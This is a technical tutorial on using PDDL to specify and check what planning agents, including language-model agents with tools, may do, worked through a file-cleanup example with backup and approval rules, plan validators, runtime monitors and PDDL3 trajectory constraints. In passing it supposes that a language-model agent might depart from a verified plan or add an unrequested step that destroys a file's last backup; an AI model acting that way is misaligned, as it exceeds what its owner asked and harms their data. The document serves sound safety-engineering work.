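# Specifying and checking what planning agents may do with the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL)

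## What a planning specification is and where PDDL came from

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. The planner takes a description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from that situation. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard language for such descriptions. A committee under Drew McDermott of Yale University published it in 1998 for a competition in which several planners worked on the same problems. More recently, researchers have combined PDDL with AI agents that act on a user's behalf, where a written description of the permitted actions can also limit what the agent does.

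### Facts, actions and valid plans

An agent might have to free disk space by deleting files, for an owner who does not want to lose any file that has no backup. The specification is all the PDDL text about this task. Helmert's *An Introduction to PDDL* puts the predicates and actions in a domain file, and the objects, initial state and goal in a problem file. The rules about deleting files are in the domain file, so only the problem file changes from one disk to the next.

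A predicate is a property or relation that can be true or false of things. Applying a predicate to a particular object gives a fact, such as `(backed-up f1)` for the file f1. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. With two files, f1 and f2, and three predicates (`on-disk`, `backed-up` and `freed`, meaning the file's space is available again), there are six possible facts and so at most 64 states. The number of states stays finite even in ADL, a richer form of PDDL. *Expressiveness of ADL and Golog* concludes from this that a program can in principle always determine whether a plan exists.

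In its simplest form, a classical planning task consists of:

- a finite set F of facts;
- a set A of ground actions, where each action a has a precondition pre(a), a set of facts it adds, add(a), and a set of facts it removes, del(a);
- an initial state I, which is a subset of F;
- a goal G, the facts that must be true at the end.

The domain contains action schemas with variables. Replacing the variables with objects gives the ground actions, so an author does not write them one by one. In the example, `back-up` requires the file to be on the disk and adds the fact that it has a backup. `delete-file` requires the file to be on the disk and to have a backup; it removes `on-disk` and adds `freed`.

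The specification allows an action a in a state s when every fact in pre(a) belongs to s. The state that follows is

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action means removing the facts it makes false, then adding the facts it makes true, and leaving everything else unchanged. Descriptions of PDDL differ on the order. *Handling ADL* puts removal first, while Bacchus (2000), in *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition*, lists adding first. The order matters only if one action adds and removes the same fact, which can happen by accident. In Helmert's example, a robot moves from room x to room y, and the action adds the robot's presence in y and removes its presence in x. The precondition does not require the rooms to differ. If the robot "moves" from room A to room A, removing first leaves it in room A, while adding first leaves it nowhere. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998),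 in *PDDL*, the original manual of the language, avoid the problem in their example by forbidding a briefcase to move to where it already is.

A plan is a sequence of ground actions a₁, …, aₙ. Starting from s₀ = I, the successor rule gives a state sᵢ after each action aᵢ. The plan is valid if the specification allows each aᵢ in the preceding state sᵢ₋₁ and the final state sₙ contains every fact in G. If the specification also constrains the states along the way, the plan must satisfy those constraints too. The empty plan is valid only if the goal already holds in s₀.

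Suppose that both files are on the disk, that only f1 has a backup, and that the goal is to free the space of both. This plan is valid:

| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `(on-disk f1)`, `(on-disk f2)`, `(backed-up f1)` |
| `(delete-file f1)` | `(on-disk f2)`, `(backed-up f1)`, `(freed f1)` |
| `(back-up f2)` | `(on-disk f2)`, `(backed-up f1)`, `(backed-up f2)`, `(freed f1)` |
| `(delete-file f2)` | `(backed-up f1)`, `(backed-up f2)`, `(freed f1)`, `(freed f2)` |

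Swapping the last two actions makes the plan fail, because f2 has no backup before the step that deletes it. If the last action is left out, every remaining step is still valid, but the goal does not hold at the end.

A valid plan can do things nobody asked for, because the goal covers only the facts it names. If the disk held a third file with a backup, a plan that also deleted that file would still be valid. Helmert writes on a slide about his own example, "Everything else we don't care about." An owner who cares about anything else has to specify it.

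### The assumptions

The definition above depends on five assumptions about the world, and each can fail on a real disk.

- Every action has one certain outcome. After `(delete-file f1)` the file is gone, and the description has no place for a disk error or a refused permission.
- The author knows the initial state completely, which here means knowing for every file whether a backup exists.
- Nothing else changes the world. No user edits f2 between its backup and its deletion, and no other program fills the disk in the meantime.
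- Facts that the initial state does not list are false. Ghallab and colleagues make this the default, and a domain has to declare a special requirement, `:open-world`, to switch it off.
- Facts that an action does not mention stay as they were. Deleting f1 from the disk does not touch `(backed-up f1)`, so the backup still exists afterwards.

Treating unlisted facts as false can prevent or permit unsafe actions, depending on the fact. If the author forgets to list `(backed-up f2)`, the worst result is a needless second backup. But suppose `delete-file` also required that no program has the file open, and the author forgot to list `(in-use f2)`. The specification would then allow f2 to be deleted while it is open.

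### STRIPS, ADL and the 1998 manual

The assumptions predate PDDL and go back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) built for research on a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. An earlier planner by their colleague Cordell Green worked entirely by proving theorems in logic. It ran into the frame problem, which is that a logical description of an action must also cover everything the action leaves unchanged, and it could not get past trivial tasks. Fikes and Nilsson kept the theorem prover for questions about a single state and used a separate search to move between states. They gave each action a precondition, a list of formulas to add, and a list of formulas to delete. For instance, pushing object k from m to n requires the robot and the object to be at m, deletes both of those facts, and adds that both are at n.

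In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) described their approach as a practical way around the frame problem. They considered the representation of actions arguably the work's main technical contribution, and the idea that an action affects only what its lists mention became known as the "STRIPS assumption". They also called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and noted that a satisfactory formal account came only many years later. The limits they named included that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took effectively no time, and that nothing changed except through the plan.

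When the robot, Shakey, carried out a plan, the state it reached often differed from the one the planner had predicted, because the description was wrong, the robot's movements were inexact, or both. Fikes and Nilsson therefore added an execution monitor. For each point in the plan, it computed a "kernel", the facts that must hold there for the remaining steps to succeed. In the disk example, the kernel just before the last action contains `(on-disk f2)`, `(backed-up f2)` and `(freed f1)`. It omits `(backed-up f1)` because nothing later in the plan depends on it. If no kernel held after a step, the system planned again. The monitor took the robot's sensor readings as correct, so it could detect wrong predictions but not wrong readings.

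A STRIPS action also makes the same changes wherever it applies. This is awkward for many ordinary actions, such as moving a briefcase, which moves whatever is inside it. Pednault (1989), in *ADL*, set out the Action Description Language, a richer formalism in which effects can depend on the state. Ghallab and colleagues use his briefcase problem as their first example, in which the briefcase and a dictionary should end up at the office, and a paycheck that starts inside the briefcase should stay at home. What PDDL users call ADL today adds negation, "or" and quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") to preconditions, and conditions to effects. *On the Relative Expressiveness of ADL and Golog* points out that it differs in some respects from Pednault's original.

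By the late 1990s researchers needed a shared notation to compare planners. An eight-member committee chaired by McDermott created PDDL for the 1998 competition by adapting the manual of a planner from the University of Washington. Five planners took part. ICAPS's *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, a page in the archive of the main planning conference, describes a first round with a STRIPS track and an ADL track, and no clear overall winner. McDermott (2000), in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, added that all five planners solved problems in the STRIPS framework with slight extensions, and that the attempt to cover other forms of planning failed because of technical and organisational problems. As a result, much of the 1998 language went unused. Bacchus reduced it to a subset for the 2000 competition, and ICAPS's *PDDL2.1* records that Maria Fox and Derek Long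 then extended that subset with numbers and actions that take time.

Ghallab and colleagues on the 1998 committee decided that PDDL should express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning the predicates, the possible actions and their effects, and that decision has lasted. They left out "advice", the hints most planners need about which action to try for which goal. In the disk example, the rule that `delete-file` requires a backup is physics, and a tip to start with the largest files is advice. The committee expected each planner's developers to add advice in their own way, and proposed a notation for it that other planners could ignore without changing the meaning of the domain.

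On a real computer, the operating system will delete f2 whether or not a backup exists, so the precondition on `delete-file` is the owner's rule rather than "physics". The rule is written where a physical impossibility would go, but it binds the agent only if some program enforces it. The 1998 manual has a separate construct for such rules, called a "safety constraint", and its example is a software robot that must not delete files unless they have a copy on tape.

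### Three ways to use a specification with a language-model agent

A large language model produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act through tools, which are functions that do things like read a file, query a database or send an email. To make a tool call, the model outputs a function's name and arguments, and the software runs the function and returns the result to the model. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with a set of tools and an environment that the tools read or change. The agent's execution trace is the record of all its tool calls, with their arguments and results.

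A tool call resembles a ground action. Deleting the file f1 through a tool corresponds to `(delete-file f1)`, and the tool's definition corresponds to the action schema. But the action only changes a description during planning, so someone has to make sure that the tool does what the schema describes. Fikes and Nilsson made the same distinction in 1971, when they warned readers not to confuse an operator with the routine that makes the robot move.

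Because PDDL leaves out advice, a specification does not depend on who picks the actions. A planner can pick them, as in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), where a language model turns a request in ordinary language into a PDDL problem for an existing domain and a conventional planner solves it. A sound planner returns only valid plans, so the language model cannot add a forbidden step, but it can still describe the situation wrongly. If it omits an object or some of the initial facts, the problem is often invalid or unsolvable, which quickly reveals the mistake. A false `(backed-up f2)` in the initial state is harder to notice, because the planner still returns a valid plan. That plan deletes both files in two steps, and f2 is lost because it has no backup.

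The agent can also write the plan itself and submit it to a validator, a program that steps through a finished plan using the successor rule. PDDL has supported this use since its first release in 1998, which included a "solution checker" that returned yes or no. He and colleagues give a recent example of the same kind of check, though in their own plan notation rather than PDDL. An airline's policy requires an agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that none of its flights has already taken place. The agent's plan omits this step, so the verifier rejects the plan before any tool runs. Such a check needs the complete plan in advance, which restricts agents that learn what to do next from the result of the last call. He and colleagues address this by letting plans branch on results, which a classical PDDL plan cannot do because it is a single sequence.

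A runtime monitor sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call just before it runs, without needing a plan. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the enforcing program should be independent of the agent, so that safety does not depend on the agent's willingness to follow rules. If the agent tries to delete f2 before it is backed up, the monitor finds no `(backed-up f2)` in the current state and blocks the call. In *MENTOR* (2026), the agent also receives advice after a block, such as the name of a call it has to make first. Such a monitor checks preconditions against the current state and does not use the goal, so it can keep an agent within the rules but leave it stuck with the task half done.

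Work on language-model agents covers all of these moments, but mostly without PDDL. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and classed 15 as checking before execution, 8 during it and 6 only afterwards, when a check can inform an audit but no longer prevent harm. Thirteen of the 38 used temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about order in time, and three used classical planning. These counts are rough. A repeat of the search found eleven relevant studies outside the original set, including a PDDL planning framework for agents.

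Developers can also combine the uses. He and colleagues verify the plan first and then monitor every call, because a language model given a correct plan may still depart from it.

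## Writing the actions an agent may take

Planners, validators and runtime monitors can all work from the same two PDDL files, so the agent may do whatever those files allow. For an owner to accept the file clean-up, it must also require their approval for each deletion. The predicate `freed` can be removed, since it only represented the absence of `on-disk`, which richer versions of PDDL can express directly. In the version below, both files to be cleaned up start without a backup, and `delete-file` is renamed `delete`.

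### The domain file

```
(define (domain file-cleanup)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :negative-preconditions)
  (:types file)
  (:predicates
    (on-disk ?f - file)
    (backed-up ?f - file)
    (approved ?f - file))

  (:action back-up
    :parameters (?f - file)
    :precondition (on-disk ?f)
    :effect (backed-up ?f))

  (:action request-approval
    :parameters (?f - file)
    :precondition (on-disk ?f)
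    :effect (approved ?f))

  (:action delete
    :parameters (?f - file)
    :precondition (and (on-disk ?f) (backed-up ?f) (approved ?f))
    :effect (not (on-disk ?f)))
)
```

PDDL uses nested lists in parentheses, like the programming language Lisp. A name that starts with a question mark is a variable, and a semicolon starts a comment.

The `:requirements` line lists the language features the files use, so that a planner can reject a domain it cannot handle. Without this line, a planner assumes only `:strips`. Long (2003), in *Requirements*, lists the flags for PDDL2.1, including `:negative-preconditions`, which permits `not` in conditions. The clean-up domain includes this flag for the goal, which has the same form as a precondition. None of the domain's actions has a negative precondition, and the `not` in the effect of `delete` only removes a fact, which needs no flag.

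The `:types` line declares one type, `file`. A planner then fills `?f` only with files, which matters once a problem also contains drives or users. Types can have subtypes. Declaring `log - file` would make every log count as a file, so all three actions would also apply to logs. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a practical guide, warns that the hyphen needs a space on each side. Names may contain hyphens, so `?f-file` is a single variable with no type.

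Predicates have no built-in meaning. The declaration fixes only their names and arguments, and the initial state and the actions' effects determine when they are true. An author could replace `backed-up` with `p17` throughout, and a planner would find the same plans. The people who build the backup tool and fill in the initial state have to make sure that `backed-up` corresponds to an actual copy on another drive.

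Each action schema has parameters, a precondition and an effect. In this example, `request-approval` always adds `approved`, so the model omits the possibility that an owner refuses. The precondition is optional, and Ghallab and colleagues specify that an action without one is always executable. Leaving a condition out of a precondition therefore never blocks an action, although leaving a fact out of the state description often does.

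### The problem file

```
(define (problem clean-two-files)
  (:domain file-cleanup)
  (:objects f1 f2 - file)
  (:init (on-disk f1) (on-disk f2))
  (:goal (and (not (on-disk f1)) (not (on-disk f2))))
)
```

The `:domain` line names the domain defined in the first file. Green and Dolejsi write in *Domain*, a page of a community wiki on planning, that most planners never check whether the names match, though some do.

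A path such as `/home/ana/Report.txt` cannot be a name in the `:objects` line, because a PDDL name must start with a letter and contain only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. PDDL also ignores case, so if an author shortened paths to bare file names, `Report` and `report` would become one object, although many disks store them as two files. The program that turns a real disk into a problem file therefore has to assign names like `f1` and record which file each one stands for. If it mixes up two entries, a valid plan can delete the wrong file.

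The initial state lists two facts, so the other four are false. The author could also write the goal once for any number of files, as `(forall (?f - file) (not (on-disk ?f)))`, with the flag `:universal-preconditions`. That version requires deleting every file in the problem, including any the author listed for another reason.

### What the two files allow

As before, three predicates and two files give 6 facts and 64 conceivable states. Three schemas and two files give 6 ground actions.

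Only 25 of the 64 states are reachable from the initial state. A file on the disk may or may not have a backup, and may or may not have approval, which makes four possible situations. A deleted file must have both, because `delete` requires them and no action removes them. That makes five situations per file, and since the two files do not affect each other, there are 5 × 5 = 25 reachable states.

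The shortest plan has 6 steps, because each file needs all three of its actions and no action serves both files. One such plan is `(back-up f1)`, `(request-approval f1)`, `(delete f1)`, `(back-up f2)`, `(request-approval f2)`, `(delete f2)`. The six steps can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders. Each file's deletion must come after its other two steps, which is true in a third of the orders. The conditions for the two files are independent, so 720 ÷ 9 = 80 orders are valid. The specification does not rank these orders, so an owner who would rather answer both approval requests before any copying starts has to specify that separately.

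A problem with n files has 3n ground actions, 8ⁿ conceivable states and 5ⁿ reachable states. Ten files give 30 ground actions and 9,765,625 reachable states.

In this specification, the owner's only protection is the pair of conditions `(backed-up ?f)` and `(approved ?f)` in the precondition of `delete`. Suppose the author drops them. The shortest plan shrinks to `(delete f1)`, `(delete f2)`. This plan is valid, since both files are on the disk at the start and neither is at the end, but it destroys the only copy of each. The goal doesn't mention backups, so a planner that looks for a short plan will tend to leave them out. All 64 states are now reachable. The 39 new ones are exactly the states in which at least one file has been deleted without being both backed up and approved.

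### Choosing the form of a precondition

The 1998 grammar allowed negated conditions in any precondition, Bacchus removed them from STRIPS actions for the 2000 competition, and PDDL2.1 gave them their own flag. Planning.Wiki rates planners' support for them as low and authors' use of them as high. If a planner rejects them, the usual workaround is to add a second predicate such as `off-disk`, which every action must keep opposite to `on-disk`. If an action updates only one of the pair, the file ends up both on and off the disk, or neither, and a parser will not report an error.

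A permission is usually safer written as a positive fact, even where `not` is available. If the author forgets to list the relevant fact, the precondition `(not (in-use ?f))` allows the deletion, while `(closed ?f)` blocks it.

Disjunctive preconditions express rules with alternatives. If temporary files need no approval, the author can write `(or (approved ?f) (temporary ?f))`. Green and Dolejsi's *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)* lists this feature as having high support but low use. One probable reason for the low use is that the author can write two schemas instead, `delete-approved` and `delete-temporary`. The author then has to keep the remaining conditions identical in both, but a reader can tell from the record of an agent's actions which rule permitted each deletion.

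Quantified preconditions refer to all objects or to at least one. `(forall (?p - program) (not (has-open ?p ?f)))` requires that no program has the file open. It applies to whatever programs the problem file lists and is automatically true if the file lists none. `(exists (?d - drive) (copy-on ?f ?d))` requires a copy on some drive. Authors often replace `exists` with an extra parameter, making the action `(delete ?f ?d)`. This makes little difference to a planner, although three drives turn two ground deletions into six. It matters for an agent because the real deletion tool takes a file and no drive, so a monitor would have to guess which drive to fill in.

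### Effects, and the briefcase

Ghallab and colleagues stress that preconditions may express considerably more than effects. A precondition is tested in a state that is already fixed, where any formula is either true or false, while an effect has to produce the next state. If an action had the effect `(or (backed-up f1) (backed-up f2))`, nobody could tell which file now had a copy, and the successor rule would no longer give a single result. An `exists` in an effect fails for the same reason.

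`forall` and `when` cause no such trouble, because once the current state is known they reduce to a definite list of facts to add and remove. (*Domain*, the wiki page, rules out `forall` in effects, but the 1998 grammar and Bacchus's subset both include it.) `when` introduces a conditional effect, one that occurs only if some condition holds before the action. The standard example is Pednault's briefcase, which carries along whatever is in it. With clearer names than the 1998 manual uses, moving it looks like this:

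```
(:action move-briefcase
  :parameters (?from ?to - location)
  :precondition (and (at briefcase ?from) (not (= ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (at briefcase ?to) (not (at briefcase ?from))
    (forall (?x - item)
      (when (inside ?x)
        (and (at ?x ?to) (not (at ?x ?from)))))))
```

To apply the action, a planner checks whether each item is inside the briefcase and, if so, changes that item's location as well. If the goal is to have the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home, a shortest plan is to take out the paycheck, put in the dictionary, and then move the briefcase. A plan that skips the first step fails because the paycheck ends up at the office.

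To move everything in one step, plain STRIPS would need a separate action for each possible set of contents, which means 2ⁿ actions for n items, or 1,024 for ten. Bacchus kept conditional effects in his ADL subset but forbade putting one `when` inside another, to avoid constructions whose meaning is harder to define.

Rules about what an agent may do belong in preconditions, and `when` is for differences in what an action brings about. The manual's action for putting an object into the briefcase uses a `when`, not the precondition, to check that the object is in the same place as the briefcase. The action is therefore always allowed, and if the object is elsewhere nothing happens. This is harmless in a puzzle. But suppose `delete` required only `on-disk` and had the effect `(when (and (backed-up ?f) (approved ?f)) (not (on-disk ?f)))`. In the model, deleting a file without a backup would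 change nothing. A monitor that checks preconditions would allow the call, and the real tool would delete the file.

### What later versions add

The planning competitions of 2002, 2004 and 2006 used PDDL2.1, PDDL2.2 and PDDL3.0, respectively. The last three rows of the table list separate extensions.

| Extension | What it adds | Example for the clean-up | Worth its cost when |
|---|---|---|---|
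| PDDL2.1, numbers | Quantities, arithmetic, a measure to minimise or maximise | Free 20 gigabytes, whichever files that takes | A rule or goal depends on an amount |
| PDDL2.1, durations | Actions with a start, an end and conditions in between | A backup takes ten minutes | Actions overlap or have deadlines |
| PDDL2.2, derived predicates | Facts that follow from other facts by a rule | Everything inside a protected folder is protected, at any depth | A condition follows a chain of relations |
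| PDDL2.2, timed initial literals | Facts that change at times known in advance | The backup server is available from 9 to 17 | Fixed time windows matter |
| PDDL3.0 | Trajectory constraints and preferences | Preferably keep the newest file | A rule concerns the whole course of the plan, or may give way |
| PDDL+ | Processes and events that no agent chooses | A log grows until the disk is full and a service stops | The world changes by itself while the agent works |
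| Probabilistic effects (PPDDL) | Several outcomes with probabilities | One backup in fifty fails | The author knows the failure rates |
| Non-deterministic effects | Several outcomes without probabilities | The owner approves or refuses | The agent must cope with every outcome |

In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long cite Helmert's proof that planning becomes undecidable once a specification contains numeric expressions, even the limited kind they adopted. This means no program can determine, for every such task, whether a plan exists, though one always can for the clean-up task. Adding a measure to optimise may also leave a task with no best plan. If an owner asked for the plan that makes the most backups, the agent could copy the same file for ever, and each longer plan would score higher. Fox and Long describe the same problem with a vehicle that refuels without limit, and add that no general procedure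 can detect such cases.

Fox and Long also kept numbers out of action parameters so that the set of ground actions stays finite. An action for flying at a chosen altitude is possible only if the domain's author lists a finite set of altitudes as objects. The same restriction affects agents whose tools take numbers as arguments, such as a tool that transfers a sum of money or trims a log file to a given size. The domain's author has to offer a few fixed amounts or leave the amount out of the specification.

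With durations, the backup could look like this:

```
(:durative-action back-up
  :parameters (?f - file)
  :duration (= ?duration 10)
  :condition (and (at start (on-disk ?f)) (over all (on-disk ?f)))
  :effect (at end (backed-up ?f)))
```

The file must be on the disk when the copying starts and must stay there until it ends. Other actions, including work on the second file, can run in the meantime. PDDL2.1 forbids an action to rely on a fact at the instant another action makes it true, so the deletion has to start at least a moment after the backup ends. If the author had put `(backed-up ?f)` under `at start` and left out the `over all` condition, a planner could delete the file before the copy was complete. For limited resources, Fox and Long recommend the cautious approach of subtracting what an action uses when it starts and adding what it produces when it ends. A backup would then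 reserve its space on the target drive immediately, and a slow deletion would release space only once it had finished.

The International Planning Competition's page on PDDL2.2 describes the 2004 additions as relatively moderate, because the committee thought that planners still had enough trouble with the 2002 extensions. Derived predicates had been in the 1998 language as "axioms", but no competition had used them. Actions cannot change a derived fact directly. A rule such as "a file is protected if its folder is protected, or lies inside a protected folder" updates the facts automatically. Without it, every action that moves a folder would have to update every file below it. Timed initial literals represent changes that happen whatever the agent does, whereas a process in PDDL+ can start or stop because of the agent's actions.

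Probabilistic and non-deterministic effects change what counts as a solution. If the owner may refuse, no fixed sequence of six steps is certain to work, so the planner has to return instructions that depend on what happens.

Most planners accept only part of PDDL, so an author cannot count on a given feature being supported. According to its documentation, *PDDL support*, one current planner handles all of ADL, derived predicates and action costs, but it rejects parameters declared with a choice of types and accepts only whole numbers as costs. Some planners never fill two parameters of an action with the same object, which can make a solvable task unsolvable. Programs also differ in the requirements flag they use for action costs. The validator VAL requires `:fluents`, some planners require `:action-costs`, and others recognise neither. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* advises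 authors to use the simplest constructs that can express the problem, which seems right for a specification that several programs will read.

### Common errors and how they show

| Error | Example in the clean-up files | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or extra parenthesis | `(:action delete)` | The parser stops, sometimes many lines further on |
| Misspelt keyword | `:preconditions` | A strict parser rejects it; if a lenient one skips it, the action has no precondition |
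| Hyphen without spaces | `f1 f2-file` | The parser does not recognise `f2` later in the file |
| Misspelt predicate | `(backedup ?f)` in a precondition | The parser reports an undeclared name, or the planner finds no plan |
| Missing `not` in an effect | `delete` adds `on-disk` | The planner finds no plan |
| Missing action | No `request-approval` | The planner finds no plan |
| Missing initial fact | No `(on-disk f2)` | The plan has three steps instead of six, and `f2` stays on the real disk |
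| Missing precondition | `delete` does not require `approved` | The plan has four steps instead of six |

The errors in the last two rows are dangerous because the planner still succeeds, and the plan even looks more efficient. When the initial fact is missing, PDDL treats `f2` as already gone, so the negative goal for `f2` is met without any action.

Experts make these errors as well. In the online version of the 1998 manual, the briefcase domain declares `in` with two arguments but uses it with one, and a stray parenthesis closes the action `take-out` before its parameters. Fox and Long's paper has a vehicle example in which one fact reads `(acessible truck Rome Paris)`. The truck has fuel for a single trip, and the misspelled fact describes its only direct road to Paris. A parser that checks names would catch the misspelling. Without that check, the task would have no solution and the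 user would get no hint why. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) found a subtler case in a competition domain about planetary rovers. A rover's store should always be either full or empty, but a program that derives such invariants from the actions could not derive this one, because the domain's author had described the action `drop` incorrectly.

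Tools can help people find some of the errors in a domain. In a user test reported in *MyPDDL* (Strobel and Kirsch, 2020), people with syntax highlighting found 36% more errors in a faulty domain than people without it. *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes* (Sleath and Bercher, 2023) lists errors that software could detect and tests well-known planners and editors on flawed domains. Besides syntax errors, the list includes warning signs such as a predicate that no action ever changes, which would point to the missing `request-approval` above. None of the tools found every error, and no tool was better than another in every respect. Some developers may have fixed their tools since.

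None of these checks can detect that an owner wanted an approval rule that is missing from the file. PDDL written by language models can also pass these checks and still be wrong. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), open-source models repeatedly wrote `preconditions` instead of `precondition`, an error that a strict parser catches. By 2026, *ALPSBench* found mostly correct syntax and executable plans, but the plans seldom worked in the reference version of the domain. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) reports wrong preconditions and effects even in successful runs, where nothing had exposed them.

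## Writing goals and constraints on the whole course of action

A rule in the clean-up files can be either a goal, which applies to the final state, or a precondition, which applies to the state in which the agent takes a particular action. Neither can express a rule like "a copy of the file must exist at every moment", which concerns every state along the way. PDDL3, the version of the language for the 2006 competition, added trajectory constraints to express such rules.

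### A plan that loses the file

Backup drives fill up as well, so someone might add an action that removes a backup:

```
(:action purge-backup
  :parameters (?f - file)
  :precondition (backed-up ?f)
  :effect (not (backed-up ?f)))
```

Suppose the problem has one file, `f1`, which is on the disk without a backup, and the goal is `(not (on-disk f1))`. The agent takes four steps:

| State | Action that leads to it | On disk | Backed up | Approved | On disk or backed up |
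|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (start) | yes | no | no | yes |
| s₁ | `(back-up f1)` | yes | yes | no | yes |
| s₂ | `(request-approval f1)` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| s₃ | `(delete f1)` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| s₄ | `(purge-backup f1)` | no | no | yes | **no** |

All four actions meet their preconditions. `back-up` and `request-approval` need the file to be on the disk, which it is in s₀ and s₁. `delete` needs all three facts, which are true in s₂. `purge-backup` needs a backup, which exists in s₃. The goal holds in s₄, and the file had a backup before the agent deleted it, but no copy of the file is left.

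A planner that searches for short plans would stop after `delete`. But it would have to include the fourth step if the goal also required space on the backup drive, and a language-model agent told to free space might add that step without being asked.

### The constraint operators

*Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) defines each constraint over the sequence of states s₀, …, sₙ that a plan generates. In the table, φ and ψ are conditions on a single state, and tᵢ is the time of state sᵢ. In a plan without durations, time is the number of steps so far, and actions that happen in parallel count as one step. The last column applies each example to the four-step plan above.

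| Constraint | True of s₀, …, sₙ when | Example | On the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(at end φ)` | φ is true in sₙ | `(at end (not (on-disk f1)))` | Holds |
| `(always φ)` | φ is true in every sᵢ | `(always (or (on-disk f1) (backed-up f1)))` | Fails at s₄ |
| `(sometime φ)` | φ is true in at least one sᵢ | `(sometime (backed-up f1))` | Holds |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | The states where φ is true form one unbroken stretch, or there are none | `(at-most-once (backed-up f1))` | Holds, s₁ to s₃ |
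| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | For every sᵢ where φ is true, ψ is true in some sⱼ with j < i | `(sometime-before (not (on-disk f1)) (backed-up f1))` | Holds |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | For every sᵢ where φ is true, ψ is true in some sⱼ with j ≥ i | `(sometime-after (not (on-disk f1)) (backed-up f1))` | Fails at s₄ |
| `(within t φ)` | φ is true in some sᵢ with tᵢ ≤ t | `(within 3 (not (on-disk f1)))` | Holds |
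| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | For every sᵢ where φ is true, ψ is true in some sⱼ with j ≥ i and tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ t | `(always-within 1 (backed-up f1) (approved f1))` | Holds |
| `(hold-during t₁ t₂ φ)` | φ is true from t₁ up to, but not including, t₂ | `(hold-during 1 4 (backed-up f1))` | Holds |

`(sometime-before φ ψ)` requires ψ to hold in a state strictly earlier than the first one where φ holds, while `(sometime-after φ ψ)` requires ψ to hold in the same state as φ or a later one. If φ is already true in the initial state s₀, no plan can satisfy the `sometime-before` constraint, because there is no earlier state.

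The remaining operator, `(hold-after t φ)`, has no agreed meaning. Gerevini and Long write that φ must be true after time t, which seems to mean in every later state. They then express it with a `sometime-after` constraint and a helper fact that becomes true at t. Because the helper fact stays true to the end, that version only requires φ in the final state. *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3 via Compilation* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024) requires φ in at least one state after the t-th. On the plan above, `(hold-after 2 (backed-up f1))` holds by this definition and fails by the other two. An author who means "in every state from then on" is safer using `always` with a condition on the time.

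The position of `forall` matters too. `(sometime (forall (?f - file) (backed-up ?f)))` requires every file to have a backup at the same moment. With `forall` on the outside, each file needs only to have a backup at some moment, so the agent could back up the files one at a time and purge each backup before making the next.

Constraints can also settle the order of the six steps in the two-file problem. An owner who wants to answer both approval requests before any copying starts can now require it:

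```
(forall (?f ?g - file)
  (sometime-before (backed-up ?f) (approved ?g)))
```

This leaves 12 of the 80 valid orders. Requiring `(within 3 (not (on-disk f1)))` instead leaves 4, because the agent has to finish with `f1` before it starts on `f2`.

Constraints go in a `:constraints` section, and the file must declare the `:constraints` flag. Gerevini and Long put constraints specific to one task in the problem file. They also allow constraints in the domain file, for safety conditions, legal rules and operating procedures that every plan must respect. A constraint in either file has the same effect as an extra goal. Action preconditions cannot contain the constraint operators.

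### Linear temporal logic on sequences that end

The operators come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to reason about how programs behave over time. Standard LTL describes infinite sequences of states. Plans end, so planning uses a version for finite sequences, which changes the meaning of some formulas. For example, "in every state, φ holds then or later" requires φ to keep recurring on an infinite sequence, but on a finite sequence it only requires φ to hold in the last state.

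`at-most-once` is easy to mistranslate into LTL. Gerevini and Long translate it as "whenever φ is true, it stays true until a state from which it is false for good". If φ is still true when the plan ends, for example because a backup still exists, there is no such state, so the translation fails even though the plan satisfies their own definition. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2022) uses a formula that also allows φ to stay true through the final state.

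PDDL3 covers only a small part of LTL. Its constraints cannot nest temporal operators, except in the combinations built into operators like `sometime-after`. Gerevini and Long also left out LTL's `next`, which refers to the following state. When several actions run concurrently, an unrelated action may cause the next change of state, in which case a condition using `next` would apply to the wrong state.

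### Restricting one action or every action

The owner could prevent the loss in the example with a precondition, by making `purge-backup` require `(on-disk ?f)`. That works if whoever adds the action thinks of it. The alternative is to put the rule itself in the domain file:

```
(:constraints
  (forall (?f - file)
    (always (or (on-disk ?f) (backed-up ?f)))))
```

An `always` constraint restricts every action in the domain, including any that authors add later, whereas a precondition restricts only its own action. If next year's version adds an action `empty-backup-drive` that removes all backups at once, the constraint already forbids it whenever some file exists only on that drive.

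Without the constraint, adding `purge-backup` gives each file a sixth possible situation, deleted with no backup, which raises the number of reachable states for two files from 25 to 36. The constraint removes only the 11 new states.

The `sometime-before` constraint only requires that a backup existed at some point before the file was deleted. If `delete` did not require a backup, the agent could back up the file, purge the backup and then delete the file without violating the constraint. A precondition on `delete` prevents this, but still allows the agent to purge the backup after deleting the file. The `always` constraint rules out both sequences.

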